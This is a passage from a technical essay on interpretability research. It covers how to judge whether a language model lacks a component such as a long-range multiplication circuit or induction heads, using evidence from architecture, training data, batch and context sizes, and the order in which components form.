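The model with standard training learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ almost immediately and $c_2$ some time later, but it never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$. Once it had learned $c_2$, these four digits were the only remaining source of error. Only their errors were then changing the weights, but their loss stopped falling.

About 81% of all its answer digits were nevertheless right. If the four learned digits were always right, the four middle digits must have averaged about 62%, compared with 10% for guessing. The model had therefore learned something about the middle of the answer too. (This is hard to square with 1% of whole answers being right. If errors in different digits were independent, the figure should be between about 4% and 15%, so perhaps the digit score covers more than these eight digits.)

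A larger model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer failed in the same way, getting about 1% of answers and 80% of digits right, so extra capacity alone did not help at this scale. Bai and colleagues also cite a 2023 result in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy. A model that gets 19 out of 20 answers right clearly has some way of multiplying, although they present this result as a plateau.

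For the repair, the researchers went back to the two-layer model and standard data. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer, and trained it to output $\hat c_k$ whenever the model was about to produce $c_k$. If $z^h_k$ is the prediction from head *h*, the new loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z^h_k-\hat c_k\right)^2$$

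where λ sets the weight of the added term. In column 4 of the example, a prediction of 24 instead of 27 contributes a squared error of 9. With this change the model reached 99% without ever seeing any written working. It again learned the digits at the two ends first and then moved inwards, with $c_5$ last.

The repair shows that a network with two layers and four heads can implement a mechanism for the task, so the original failure was not due to the network being too small. Together with the swap test and the probes, the repair is good evidence that standard training had left the model without a usable running value.

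This result is weaker evidence that the lack of distant information was the whole problem, because the added loss also rewards partial sums. Suppose a model has found three of the four products in column 3. It will still get the answer digit wrong most of the time, since the missing product can change the last digit of the sum to almost anything. Standard training therefore gives it little reward for the three products it has found. The loss on the running value does reward them, because each product brings the model's estimate closer. A useful control would add a loss on $\hat c_k$ modulo 10, which depends on the same distant digits but does not reward partial sums.

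The repair also doesn't show whether other mechanisms would work. The repaired model and the first successful model learned somewhat different solutions, even though they are the same size and were trained on the same problems. Their first layers contain similar trees, but Bai and colleagues point out that one of the repaired model's second-layer heads attends to all the digits needed for an answer at once, which doesn't happen in the first model.

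### Success with different training data

In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) had already trained a transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers with more than 99.9% accuracy, without written working or a loss on the running value. They tried adding layers, writing the answer's digits in reverse order, and including a larger share of easy problems, in which the second factor had at most one nonzero digit.

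| More layers | Reversed answers | More easy problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.0% |
| no | yes | no | 0.0% |
| no | no | yes | 0.0% |
| yes | no | no | 1.6% |
| yes | yes | no | 8.7% |
| yes | no | yes | 64.9% |
| yes | yes | yes | 99.9% |

The last two rows seem to come from models of different depth. Elsewhere the paper gives 64.9% for an eight-layer model with answers in normal order and 99.9% for a 12-layer model with reversed answers. An eight-layer model with reversed answers scored 99.6%, so reversal has nearly the same effect when both models have eight layers.

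Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model also produced its answers in reverse, and its failure agrees with the 8.7% in the table. Depth and reversal are not enough, but adding easy problems made a large difference. Standard next-token training can therefore teach a transformer to multiply if the mix of problems is right. Bai and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not encourage models to learn the right long-range dependencies, but that is too general, because their model trained only on full-length problems. It isn't clear whether Qiu and colleagues' 12-layer model stores and retrieves products in a tree, because their analysis of attention concentrates on one-layer models.

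A later paper, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports 79.1% for extra depth alone and 99.9% for depth with reversal, and its table does not mention easy problems. The 2024 paper gives the same scores for its 12-layer models, which had the easy problems, so the newer table may just not list them. The later experiments also trained for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, which could have helped.

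The two papers describe in more detail what the failing models can already do. A one-layer transformer with normal digit order got 85.3% of answers right when the second factor had a single variable digit. With two variable digits at opposite ends of the second factor, its accuracy was 40% and 29% on the two answer digits where the products overlap, and 85% or more on the others. When all five digits varied, it was no better than guessing on most of the middle digits.

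The 2026 paper removed heads one at a time from a one-layer, three-head model that multiplied by a single digit. Removing one head raised the loss on products without carries from 0 to 5.6, while removing either of the others raised it to 0.6 at most. A different head mattered most for carries, so the model had working parts for both multiplying and carrying. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) similarly found that models with about 10.6 million parameters learned the smaller multiplications but struggled to add as many as nine terms at once. These models lacked a way to combine many products, which someone who saw only their wrong answers might have mistaken for an inability to multiply.

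Many discussions of this topic begin with outdated failures of large models. When Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2024, it got 6 of 100 four-by-four-digit products right and no five-by-five-digit ones. In 2025, Bai and colleagues noted that some recent proprietary models solved such problems, possibly with tools. A model that passes the numbers to a calculator may give perfect answers without containing any circuit for multiplication. To find out what is in the weights, a researcher has to turn the tools off and stop the model from writing out its working.

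### Does multiplication itself require long-range dependencies?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes from the combination of encoding and architecture, not from multiplication itself. A transformer reads the digits in a row and has a fixed number of layers to combine them, whereas each step of school long multiplication involves only a few neighbouring digits.

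Wei therefore writes two binary numbers as a grid, with the product $a_i b_j$ in row *i* and column *j*. At each step, the values outside column 0 move one row down and one column to the left. Each cell in column 0 keeps its value modulo 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, column 0 starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. After one step it is 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, then 1, 0, 0, 1. With the lowest digit at the top, this is 1001 in binary, or 9.

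A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same local rule to every cell, learned this procedure with 321 parameters. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it made no errors in tests of up to 4,096 bits. Wei tested 50 random pairs at each of the larger sizes. Five other networks, including three transformers, used the same grid and training method but fell to 0% accuracy on numbers longer than those in training. According to Wei, all five had learned the single step perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat it. That cannot be right for one of them, which takes only one cell at a time as input and so has no information about what its neighbours will pass to it.

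The grid supplies much of the solution, so Wei provided several missing parts through the encoding. Every product is in place before the automaton starts, whereas Bai and colleagues' model had to learn which digits to pair and where to store the results. The network also receives a signal for whether each cell is odd or even, and it is trained on the correct result of every step. The experiments cover only binary numbers, and Wei acknowledges that decimal carries may need a more elaborate encoding.

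The reply does weaken the claim that multiplication requires long-range dependencies. The lowest digit of a factor can alter a distant digit of the answer in any encoding, but no single step has to connect them if the information can travel one cell at a time. The claim still holds, as Wei accepts, for a two-layer transformer given the digits in a row. Such a model has to bring distant digits together somehow, and the one with standard training did not. A claim that a model lacks a long-range component should therefore state the input format and architecture, since with other choices there may be no reason to expect one.

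### Recall in recurrent models

In recurrent models, researchers could transplant the missing part directly. State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks than the LSTM. Their fixed-size state lets them process long texts with less computation than transformers, but makes them worse at recalling exact details, such as a phone number from several paragraphs back.

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) trace much of this weakness to a few heads. They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which state-space models lag behind transformers. The test requires the model to match the right option to its letter as well as to know the answer. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, a "gather head" collects each option into the last token of its line. In a later layer, an "aggregate head" attends from the end of the prompt to these tokens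 and retrieves the right one.

The researchers cut layers from the end of the model until it scored only 39% on tests of knowledge, but it still scored 66% on MMLU. In a version that kept only one gather head and one aggregate head in its last two layers, removing either head reduced the MMLU score to about 25%, the score for guessing, and left the knowledge score unchanged. A researcher who inferred missing knowledge from the poor MMLU score would therefore have named the wrong component.

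The heads were less critical in the complete model. On a task of looking up a word in a list of 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Other heads presumably did some of the same work.

Bick and colleagues made a recurrent copy of the transformer by training a state-space block to imitate each of its layers separately. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to the original's 69%, but did badly on MMLU. They then put the original layers back one at a time, without further training. Most replacements had little effect or made the copy worse, but restoring layer 17 helped a lot.

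| Model | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original transformer | 67% |
| Recurrent copy | 33% |
| Copy with one original head in layer 17 | 44% |
| Copy with two original heads in layer 17 | 50% |
| Copy with the whole of layer 17 | 50% |

This is in some ways a stronger test than the multiplication repair, because nothing else in the copy changed and the other layers served as controls for simply adding attention. The layer closed half of the gap between the copy and the original, and the two heads account for all of that benefit.

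But the copy's low score is a poor measure of what recurrent models can do, because its layers had never trained together. A finished model of the same recurrent design scored 60.7% on MMLU in the same study. The finished model also had gather and aggregate heads in the same layers as the transformer, but they were weaker and less sharply focused, so at least for MMLU the component was weak rather than absent. The gap between the two models was much larger on a test of extracting facts from web pages, where the finished recurrent model scored 20.0% and the transformer 90.8%.

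Removing the 30 heads that seemed most important for retrieval reduced the transformer's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.7%, but the recurrent model's only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues infer that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weak heads. The result fits that explanation, but they ranked the heads by removing them one at a time, which is a poor way to find a function that many heads share.

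Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, allow the opposite test of disabling a component to see whether the behaviour disappears. In Zamba2-7B, the researchers stopped nine attention heads from retrieving anything at the final position and left the recurrent layers unchanged. The recurrent layers could not take over the retrieval, and MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) has since used the same kind of ablation to identify retrieval heads when designing new hybrids.

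### Building the part by hand

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, supplied a hand-built component. Their task gives a model 10 to 20 strings from an invented language, generated by a small random machine whose rules set which symbols can follow which. The model must infer the rules from the strings and predict the next symbol. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional models, most of which did worse than simple counting unless they had a very large training set. An easier recall task did not show this difference, because nine of the ten architectures learned it with 5,000 training examples.

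The researchers then examined an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. Two early heads attended to the previous token, and a head in layer 5 attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. They call the layer 5 head an n-gram head, which is an induction head that matches a longer sequence. After *kestrel amber tin ... oak amber pine ... kestrel amber*, it would attend to *tin*, not *pine*. Probes also recovered the frequencies of two- and three-token sequences more accurately from transformers than from the other models.

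The artificial version has a fixed attention pattern. For a chosen length *n*, it attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last *n* tokens. If $A_{tj}$ is the share of attention from position *t* to position *j*, and $h_j$ the vector at position *j*, its output is

$$W_1h_t+W_2\sum_j A_{tj}h_j$$

The model learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ during training but does not have to learn which positions to attend to. The researchers inserted these heads as extra layers before training the models.

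Adding the heads improved recurrent and convolutional models on the invented languages. It also reduced the perplexity of models with 340 million parameters on natural text by up to 6.7%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a 6.7% reduction lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats per token. This gain makes it less likely that the heads are useful only for an artificial task.

Transformers also improved when they received n-gram heads, even though they can learn to form such heads themselves. An improvement after the repair is therefore weak evidence that a model had no n-gram heads beforehand. The extra layers might help any model by making it unnecessary to learn the pattern, or by providing a more exact version than it would have learned. The insertion would show that recurrent models were missing n-gram heads in particular only if it helped them considerably more than it helped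 transformers, and more than an extra layer of the same size with a random attention pattern did.

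## Checking whether the architecture and training could have produced the component

The worked examples of Bayes' rule started from an 80% chance that a model has induction heads. For a real model, that starting probability should come from its architecture and how it was trained, including the data, objective, context length, batch size and length of training. Before running any prompts, a researcher should expect induction heads to be absent if the model has only one ordinary layer or the checkpoint comes from too early in training for them to have formed. If similar models normally form them in the first 1–2% of training, a failed test at the end of training probably has a cause other than missing induction heads.

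### What one layer cannot do

In *kestrel amber tin oak kestrel*, an induction head at position 5 should attend to position 2 because *kestrel* also appears at position 1. In an ordinary one-layer transformer, the key at position 2 depends only on *amber* and the position. Replacing the first *kestrel* with *pine* would not change that key, so the head cannot use it to detect that *amber* followed *kestrel*. The head can match the key at position 1, but that position contains no information about *amber*.

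An attention head also combines information from many positions at once, so a large enough one-layer model might get round this in some less direct way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that it would have to be very large. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. Suppose that a one-layer model has *h* heads, vectors of *m* numbers and *p* bits of precision per number. To solve the task on all inputs of length *n*, it needs

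$$hmp\ge c\,n$$

for some constant *c* above zero. A two-layer model can do it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If the input grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, the minimum size of the one-layer model grows a thousandfold, while the two-layer model needs only about twice the precision.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has *k* bits. Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which, and she can send him only one message. If Bob must be able to recover any of the bits, her message has to contain at least *k* bits. Now Alice and Bob write a sequence together. Alice's bits go in every second position, and Bob puts a 0 before each of them, except that he puts a question mark before the bit he wants. The sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob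 wants the second, they get

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?\;\mathbf{0}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;\;?$$

with Alice's bits in bold. A model that solves the induction task must output 0 at the end, because 0 followed the earlier question mark.

In a one-layer model, each head's output is a weighted average over the positions. Alice can calculate her part of that average without knowing what Bob wrote, because the keys and values at her positions depend only on her own bits. For each head, she sends Bob the average of her values (*m* numbers) and her total attention weight (one number). Bob adds his part and works out the model's output, which is the bit he wanted. Her message is therefore some constant times *hmp* bits long. It must be at least *k* bits long, so *hmp* must grow in proportion to *k*, and hence to the sequence length.

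The proof allows any positional encoding and any calculation on the heads' combined output, so a larger MLP after the attention heads would not help. In practical terms, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a one-layer transformer whose size does not grow with input length cannot compute induction heads.

But the theorem limits only the product of heads, dimensions and precision. As *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out, bounds of this kind do not show that a given number of heads is too few at every dimension and precision. By my rough count of the bits in the proof, a model with 8 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers would give Alice a message of nearly 400,000 bits, so the theorem would exclude a solution only for inputs longer than about 800,000 tokens. The theorem also rules out only solutions that are exact on every possible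 input. A one-layer model could still get some repetitions right by favouring tokens that have already occurred.

For texts of a few thousand tokens, the case against one-layer models is therefore mostly experimental. The one-layer model that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed an induction head or gained much from a longer text. Sanford and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alberto Bietti and others in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task, although two-layer models learned it. Together with the theorem, these results justify a very low starting probability for an ordinary one-layer model.

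### Giving one layer access to the previous token

The word "ordinary" matters, because a small change to the architecture removes the obstacle. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at every position with the key just before it:

$$\tilde k_j=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

The model learns the value of *s* for each head during training. With *s* = 0, the key at *amber* is the key of *kestrel*. When *kestrel* occurs again, its query matches the key at *amber*, so a single head attends to *amber* and copies it, which would otherwise take two heads.

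With these "smeared keys", one-layer models gained the improvement from longer contexts that they had lacked. In models with two or more layers, the improvement came earlier in training than usual. This is better evidence than a plain comparison of one-layer and two-layer models, which differ in many other ways. The theorem doesn't cover models with smeared keys, because the keys at Alice's positions depend on what Bob wrote before them, so she can't calculate her part alone.

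Counting layers is therefore not enough to rule a component out. The researcher must also check whether anything lets a position's key depend on the token before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer does this, as do smeared keys. A short convolution, which blends each vector with its neighbours before attention, could also do it.

### When induction heads should appear

If the architecture allows the circuit, a young checkpoint may still lack it. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, but that window belongs to their particular runs. Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that would cover other settings. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, with various batch and context sizes, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, they followed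 the best prefix-matching score of any head and marked the point where it began to rise. A regression on 35 models gave

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here *U* is the number of weight updates before induction heads start to form, *B* is the batch size (the number of sequences in each update), and *C* is the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. But either change doubles the number of tokens in each update, so the total number of tokens needed rises by about 55% when the batch size doubles and about 30% when the context size doubles.

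For example, for a run with *B* = 16 and *C* = 1,024, the formula gives 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates, because $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000, $16^{0.37}$ about 2.79 and $1024^{0.62}$ about 73.5. At 16,384 tokens per update, that is about 46 million tokens. The next table compares this run with one that uses the same batch and context sizes as Pythia.

| | Small batches | Large batches |
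|---|---|---|
| Batch size and context size | 16 and 1,024 | 1,024 and 2,048 |
| Tokens per update | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| Predicted start, in updates | 2,800 | 390 |
| Predicted start, in tokens | 46 million | 820 million |
| Checkpoint at 200 million tokens | 12,200 updates: absence would be surprising | 95 updates: absence is expected |
| Checkpoint at 1,000 updates | 16 million tokens: absence is expected | 2.1 billion tokens: absence would be surprising |

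At 200 million tokens, one run has trained for more than four times as long as the predicted start of induction head formation, and the other for about a quarter as long. At 1,000 updates, the expectations reverse. A researcher therefore can't tell much from a checkpoint's token count about whether induction heads should be present without also knowing the batch size and context size.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of .986. This overstates how well the formula predicts, because both numbers include the tokens per update, which the researcher chose in advance and which vary enormously between runs. A harder test is to fit the formula on 80% of the models and predict the number of updates for the rest. In that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

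Individual predictions can be far from the observed values. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with three random seeds each. For the small-batch run in the table, induction heads started to form after about 3,200 updates on average, 15% later than predicted. With the same batch size and a context of 2,048 tokens, they started to form after about 2,900 updates, but the formula predicts 1,800. It would be unwise to call an absence surprising until a model has trained for at least twice as many updates as the formula predicts.

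Model size had no detectable effect on the timing (p = 0.97), which suggests that researchers can estimate the timing from much smaller models. But every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model with the same batch and context sizes, so the study did not test whether the formula holds for large models in other settings. The smaller models also shared a learning rate, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to change the timing.

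Accuracy improves later than prefix matching, and the lag can be long. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to accuracy on repeated sequences and got different coefficients, which put the start of the rise in accuracy at about 9,200 updates, or 150 million tokens, for the small-batch run. Between 46 and 150 million tokens, a researcher who scored only the model's top answers would probably see it fail, although its heads had already begun to match prefixes. The average rank of the correct token is a better guide, because the coefficients fitted to it put the start of improvement at about 3,400 updates. In the run with a batch size of 512, the model never appeared to learn the task when judged by accuracy, but the rank improved abruptly.

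Some models have no checkpoints early enough to show when a component formed. According to Aoyama and colleagues, OLMo's developers saved its first checkpoint after 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads had probably formed. If a first checkpoint this late has no induction heads, the researcher can't tell whether they never formed or whether they formed and disappeared before it was saved.

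### How much repetition the data need

The formula assumes that the model will eventually form induction heads, but with some training data these heads would do little to reduce the loss. This probably explains why Aoyama and colleagues' models formed none when trained on pieces of text of 16 tokens or fewer. More than 95% of pieces that short contained no repeated pair of tokens, so a head that completed repetitions would almost never have reduced the loss. In contexts this short, high raw prefix-matching scores can also arise by chance. With four tokens, a head would need a score above 0.72 to be distinguishable from chance.

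Short contexts differ from long ones in more than repetition, so the researchers also held the context size fixed and varied the share of pieces that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the scores rise faster and finish higher, but did not make them start rising earlier. When only 30% of the pieces contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

To measure repetition more exactly, they defined two quantities. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability, $P_B$, is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In *kestrel amber tin oak kestrel amber oak tin*, the last four of the eight tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.5. Only one of those four, the second *kestrel*, is followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.25.

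Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens on artificial text that imitated English word pairs, using a different combination of frequency and reliability for each model. Reliability mattered more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 produced induction heads, but a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, although both give the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense because, at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied the earlier continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

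They fitted a smooth curve to the best prefix-matching score in each model, and took the following line as the boundary between models with and without induction heads:

$$P_B=0.156\times P_A^{-0.378}$$

For a frequency of 0.1, $0.1^{-0.378}$ is about 2.39, so the boundary is at a reliability of 0.156 × 2.39, or about 0.37. The model with a reliability of 0.3 formed induction heads despite being below the boundary, because the predicted score rises gradually with reliability and the boundary only marks where it reaches 0.5. At this frequency, the predicted score is 0.03 for a reliability of 0.2, 0.24 for 0.3 and 0.83 for 0.5. A dataset just below the boundary should therefore still produce weak heads.

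The boundary also fails on natural text. The web text that Aoyama and colleagues used has an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07 in contexts of 64 tokens. At that frequency, the boundary requires a reliability of 0.30, and the curve predicts a score close to zero, but models trained on this text with 64-token contexts did form induction heads. At 1,024 tokens, the averages are 0.46 and 0.14, and heads formed even though the reliability was still below the required 0.21.

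One possible reason is that the artificial text spread repetition evenly over all words, whereas natural text probably concentrates it in names and set phrases, which a model could learn to copy while ignoring the rest. Another is that averages hide documents with far more repetition than usual. The researchers also imposed the chosen rates only on the second half of each artificial sequence, so those rates are not quite comparable with averages over whole sequences. Whatever the reason, a corpus's position below the line does not show that a model trained on it lacks induction heads.

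The two measures are still useful for comparing datasets. With the GPT-2 tokenizer and 1,024 tokens of context, the average reliability is 0.14 for the web text but 0.54 for the Pile, a mixed collection also used to train the model in the reweighting experiment below. A smaller vocabulary usually raises both measures, because it splits more words into several tokens, and those tokens recur together. Two developers using the same documents but vocabularies of different sizes could therefore give their models rather different amounts of practice at copying.

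Other properties of the data mattered besides repetition. In a further experiment with fully artificial languages, Aoyama and colleagues found that near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the language had two properties. It needed a few very common words and many rare ones, as in natural languages, and categories of words that behaved alike. Where repetition was very high, neither property made a difference. But when the underlying language contained no information about which word follows which, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with very high repetition. Some of those models could still copy, which suggests that they had found another mechanism.

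### Why longer contexts can help or hurt

In the formula, a longer context means fewer updates before induction heads form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their analysis, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples it.

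Muşat and colleagues studied a task much simpler than language modelling. The model is given a list of items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and it has to produce that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, so there is nothing to memorise. The model is a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, only 19 quantities can change during training. In their experiments, three of these made up the induction head. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third sends that label to the output. When only these three could change, the model learned at least as quickly as when all 19 could.

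The two results can both be right because a longer context affects training differently in each setting. In the minimal task, only the final prediction counts towards the loss, so adding pairs gives the model more wrong labels to choose from but no more predictions to learn from. In ordinary language modelling, every additional token is another prediction, and longer stretches of text contain more repetition. Muşat and colleagues also assume that every update uses the average over all possible data, so a longer context can't make the updates less noisy.

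Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference in much the same way. A longer context gives a model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but makes the right token harder to find. They suggest that the benefits outweighed this drawback in most of their runs, but level off as contexts grow. In one series of runs, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads may have formed later at the longest lengths, although they stress that this needs confirmation. The formula could therefore be badly wrong for models trained with very long contexts from the start.

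### Changing which predictions count

All of these comparisons change the text the model reads. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead changed how much each prediction counted during training. Their model, trained on part of the Pile, had two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters.

Wang and Murfet chose the tokens by taking an ordinarily trained model and estimating how each head would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training. One pattern in these responses linked the heads of the induction circuit to repetitions such as *the cat ... the cat*. In a medical abstract, for example, rare biological terms stood out only from their second appearance. They then trained new models with the loss on such tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the normal amount, using four models for each setting.

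With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, so models with a weight of zero mostly lacked both types of head that make up the circuit.

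This is strong evidence that the reward for predicting repeated tokens causes the circuit to form, at least in a model this small. The architecture was the same throughout, and the models with a weight of zero could still read the repetitions but were not rewarded for predicting them. Similar training also weakened induction heads in Şahin and colleagues' copy-discouraged model, which has a billion parameters.

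A complete copy of the training text would not be enough to judge whether a model should have induction heads, because some developers might exclude parts of the text from the loss for reasons unrelated to copying. If most of the repetition is in the excluded parts, the model gets much less training in copying than the text alone would suggest.

### Repeated documents

Repetition can also do harm when it occurs across the training data rather than within one context. The main evidence comes from the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, most of which it saw only once, while a small part of the data was repeated many times.

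Performance dropped sharply at an intermediate number of repeats, while a few repeats or a very large number did little harm. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that repeats made up 10% of its training, it did little better than an ordinary model with 340 million. The paper suggests that in this range the model can memorise the repeated text, but only by using a large part of its capacity.

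Repeated data damaged copying most. One test measured the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* written out 11 times in a row. Some models trained on data with 3% repeated tokens, at the most harmful number of repeats, did no better on this test than ordinary models a third of their size. Additional copies did not help the most damaged models predict the next one. Prefix matching also degraded disproportionately, but perhaps by less than the factor of two in the paper's text, since a figure caption gives an average of 1.47. This disproportionate effect disappeared at high proportions of repeated data.

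This seems to conflict with the later finding that repetition helps induction heads form, but Aoyama and colleagues' results concern only pairs of tokens that repeat within one context. The model can predict the second occurrence of such a pair by looking back at the first. When a whole document is repeated a hundred times during training, the model can instead learn to recite it from its weights, so looking back adds little.

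I would not rely on the 2022 figures for a current model. The paper notes that large models train on far more than 100 billion tokens, and that training past the worst point reduces the damage. The paper is still useful for the kind of failure it describes, in which a model can have weak induction heads because of its data, even though its architecture, batch size and length of training all suggest strong ones.

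### When the training data are undisclosed

Developers often say little about their training data, but a researcher who has the weights can still answer some questions. The model's configuration shows how many attention layers it has and whether anything mixes neighbouring tokens before attention. The researcher can usually also run the model's tokenizer on public text to see how often tokens repeat.

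The exact batch size hardly matters when judging whether a large model trained long enough to form induction heads. If a model trains on a trillion tokens, with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens in each update, the formula predicts that induction heads would start to form after about 130 updates. That prediction is too far outside the tested settings to trust, but even 5,000 updates would use only 84 billion tokens, about 8% of the run. Too little training is therefore a poor explanation for missing induction heads in such a model, though it may be the right one for a small model or an early checkpoint.

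The remaining questions are for the developer, and they should be specific:

- How long were the sequences at the start of training, and did the developer lengthen them later? A model may accept 100,000 tokens now and still have formed its early circuits on much shorter texts.
- Did every token count equally towards the loss? If not, which tokens did the developer exclude or give less weight?
- Which parts of the data did the model see more than once, and how many times?
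- Did the developer remove repeated passages within documents, or only duplicate documents?
- Do any early checkpoints exist, and how many updates and tokens does each represent?

Usually no formula predicts when a component other than an induction head will form during training, so the training method becomes the most important thing to check, as it was for the two multiplication models.

If the developer doesn't answer, the researcher can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest reasonable starting probabilities that the model has induction heads. Suppose the lowest is 60%, because the developer might have excluded copyable tokens from the loss, and the highest is 99%, because nearly all models of this kind have the heads. With the failure rates from the original example (10% with the heads and 90% without), a single failure lowers the first probability to 14% and the second to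 92%. When the range is that wide, it makes more sense to search the weights for the heads than to argue about the failure.

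## Using the order in which components form

The order in which parts of a model develop can also help a researcher judge whether one of them is missing. If component A has to form before ability B can develop, a model that has B must have formed A at some point. Suppose models needed induction heads before they could learn to translate words from examples in the prompt. A model that can translate this way would then have formed induction heads at some point, even if it now fails a copying test.

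A model may have formed A but not yet B, so the absence of B is only weak evidence about whether A is present. A can also disappear once B has formed, so the presence of B shows that A existed at some checkpoint, but not that it still exists.

Few dependencies are likely to be strict, so it helps to put a number on them. Let *r* be the probability that B develops in a model that never formed A. Suppose a researcher thinks that 80% of models of a certain kind form A, and that B develops in 90% of those. After seeing B in a model, the probability that the model formed A is

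$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9+0.2\,r}$$

If *r* is 0, seeing B makes A certain. If *r* is 0.3, seeing B raises the probability of A from 80% to 92%, and if *r* is 0.9, the probability stays at 80%. The strength of the inference depends on *r*, which we can rarely estimate from ordinary training. When nearly every model forms A, we have few models without it in which to check for B.

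### Why coming first is not enough

A model may form component A before component B only because A is easier or more useful early on, without B depending on A. Similarly, most babies crawl before they walk, but some learn to walk without ever crawling. According to Barez and colleagues, language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on how common they are, and generally learn simple statistics of their training data before more complex ones. If ten abilities appear at different times, one comes first in each of the 45 pairs, but it would be strange if the earlier ability were a prerequisite for the later one in most of them.

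Repeating the training with other random seeds doesn't solve this. Even if A comes before B in every run, the same data could produce that order without B needing A. Two abilities can also appear at about the same time because they share a part. Previous-token heads, for instance, could be useful for induction and for something unrelated.

Removing A from the finished model tests only whether the model uses A now. A network may come to depend on a structure that it could have learned to do without. To test whether B needs A to develop, a researcher has to change whether A forms during training and see what happens to B.

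### The induction phase change

The best-known claim of this kind concerns induction heads. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed a phase change, a short stretch of training in which some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply, the models began to complete repeated sequences, and the token-loss difference improved. The overall training loss showed only a small bump. They proposed that induction heads were responsible for much of in-context learning in general, so that the phase change made a wide range of abilities possible.

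The experiment with smeared keys supports only part of this hypothesis. Its measure of their benefit, the token-loss difference, mostly reflects copying, so it provides little evidence about tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) makes a similar criticism of later work, which mostly used tasks where the context contains the label to copy.

The order in ordinary training does fit the broader hypothesis, since copying developed before abstractive ability. In two runs by Şahin and colleagues, the token-loss difference of a one-billion-parameter model peaked at about 1,600 steps. Accuracy on abstractive tasks stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then began to rise. But the model might have learned the abstractive tasks at that time anyway.

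### Training without the reward for copying

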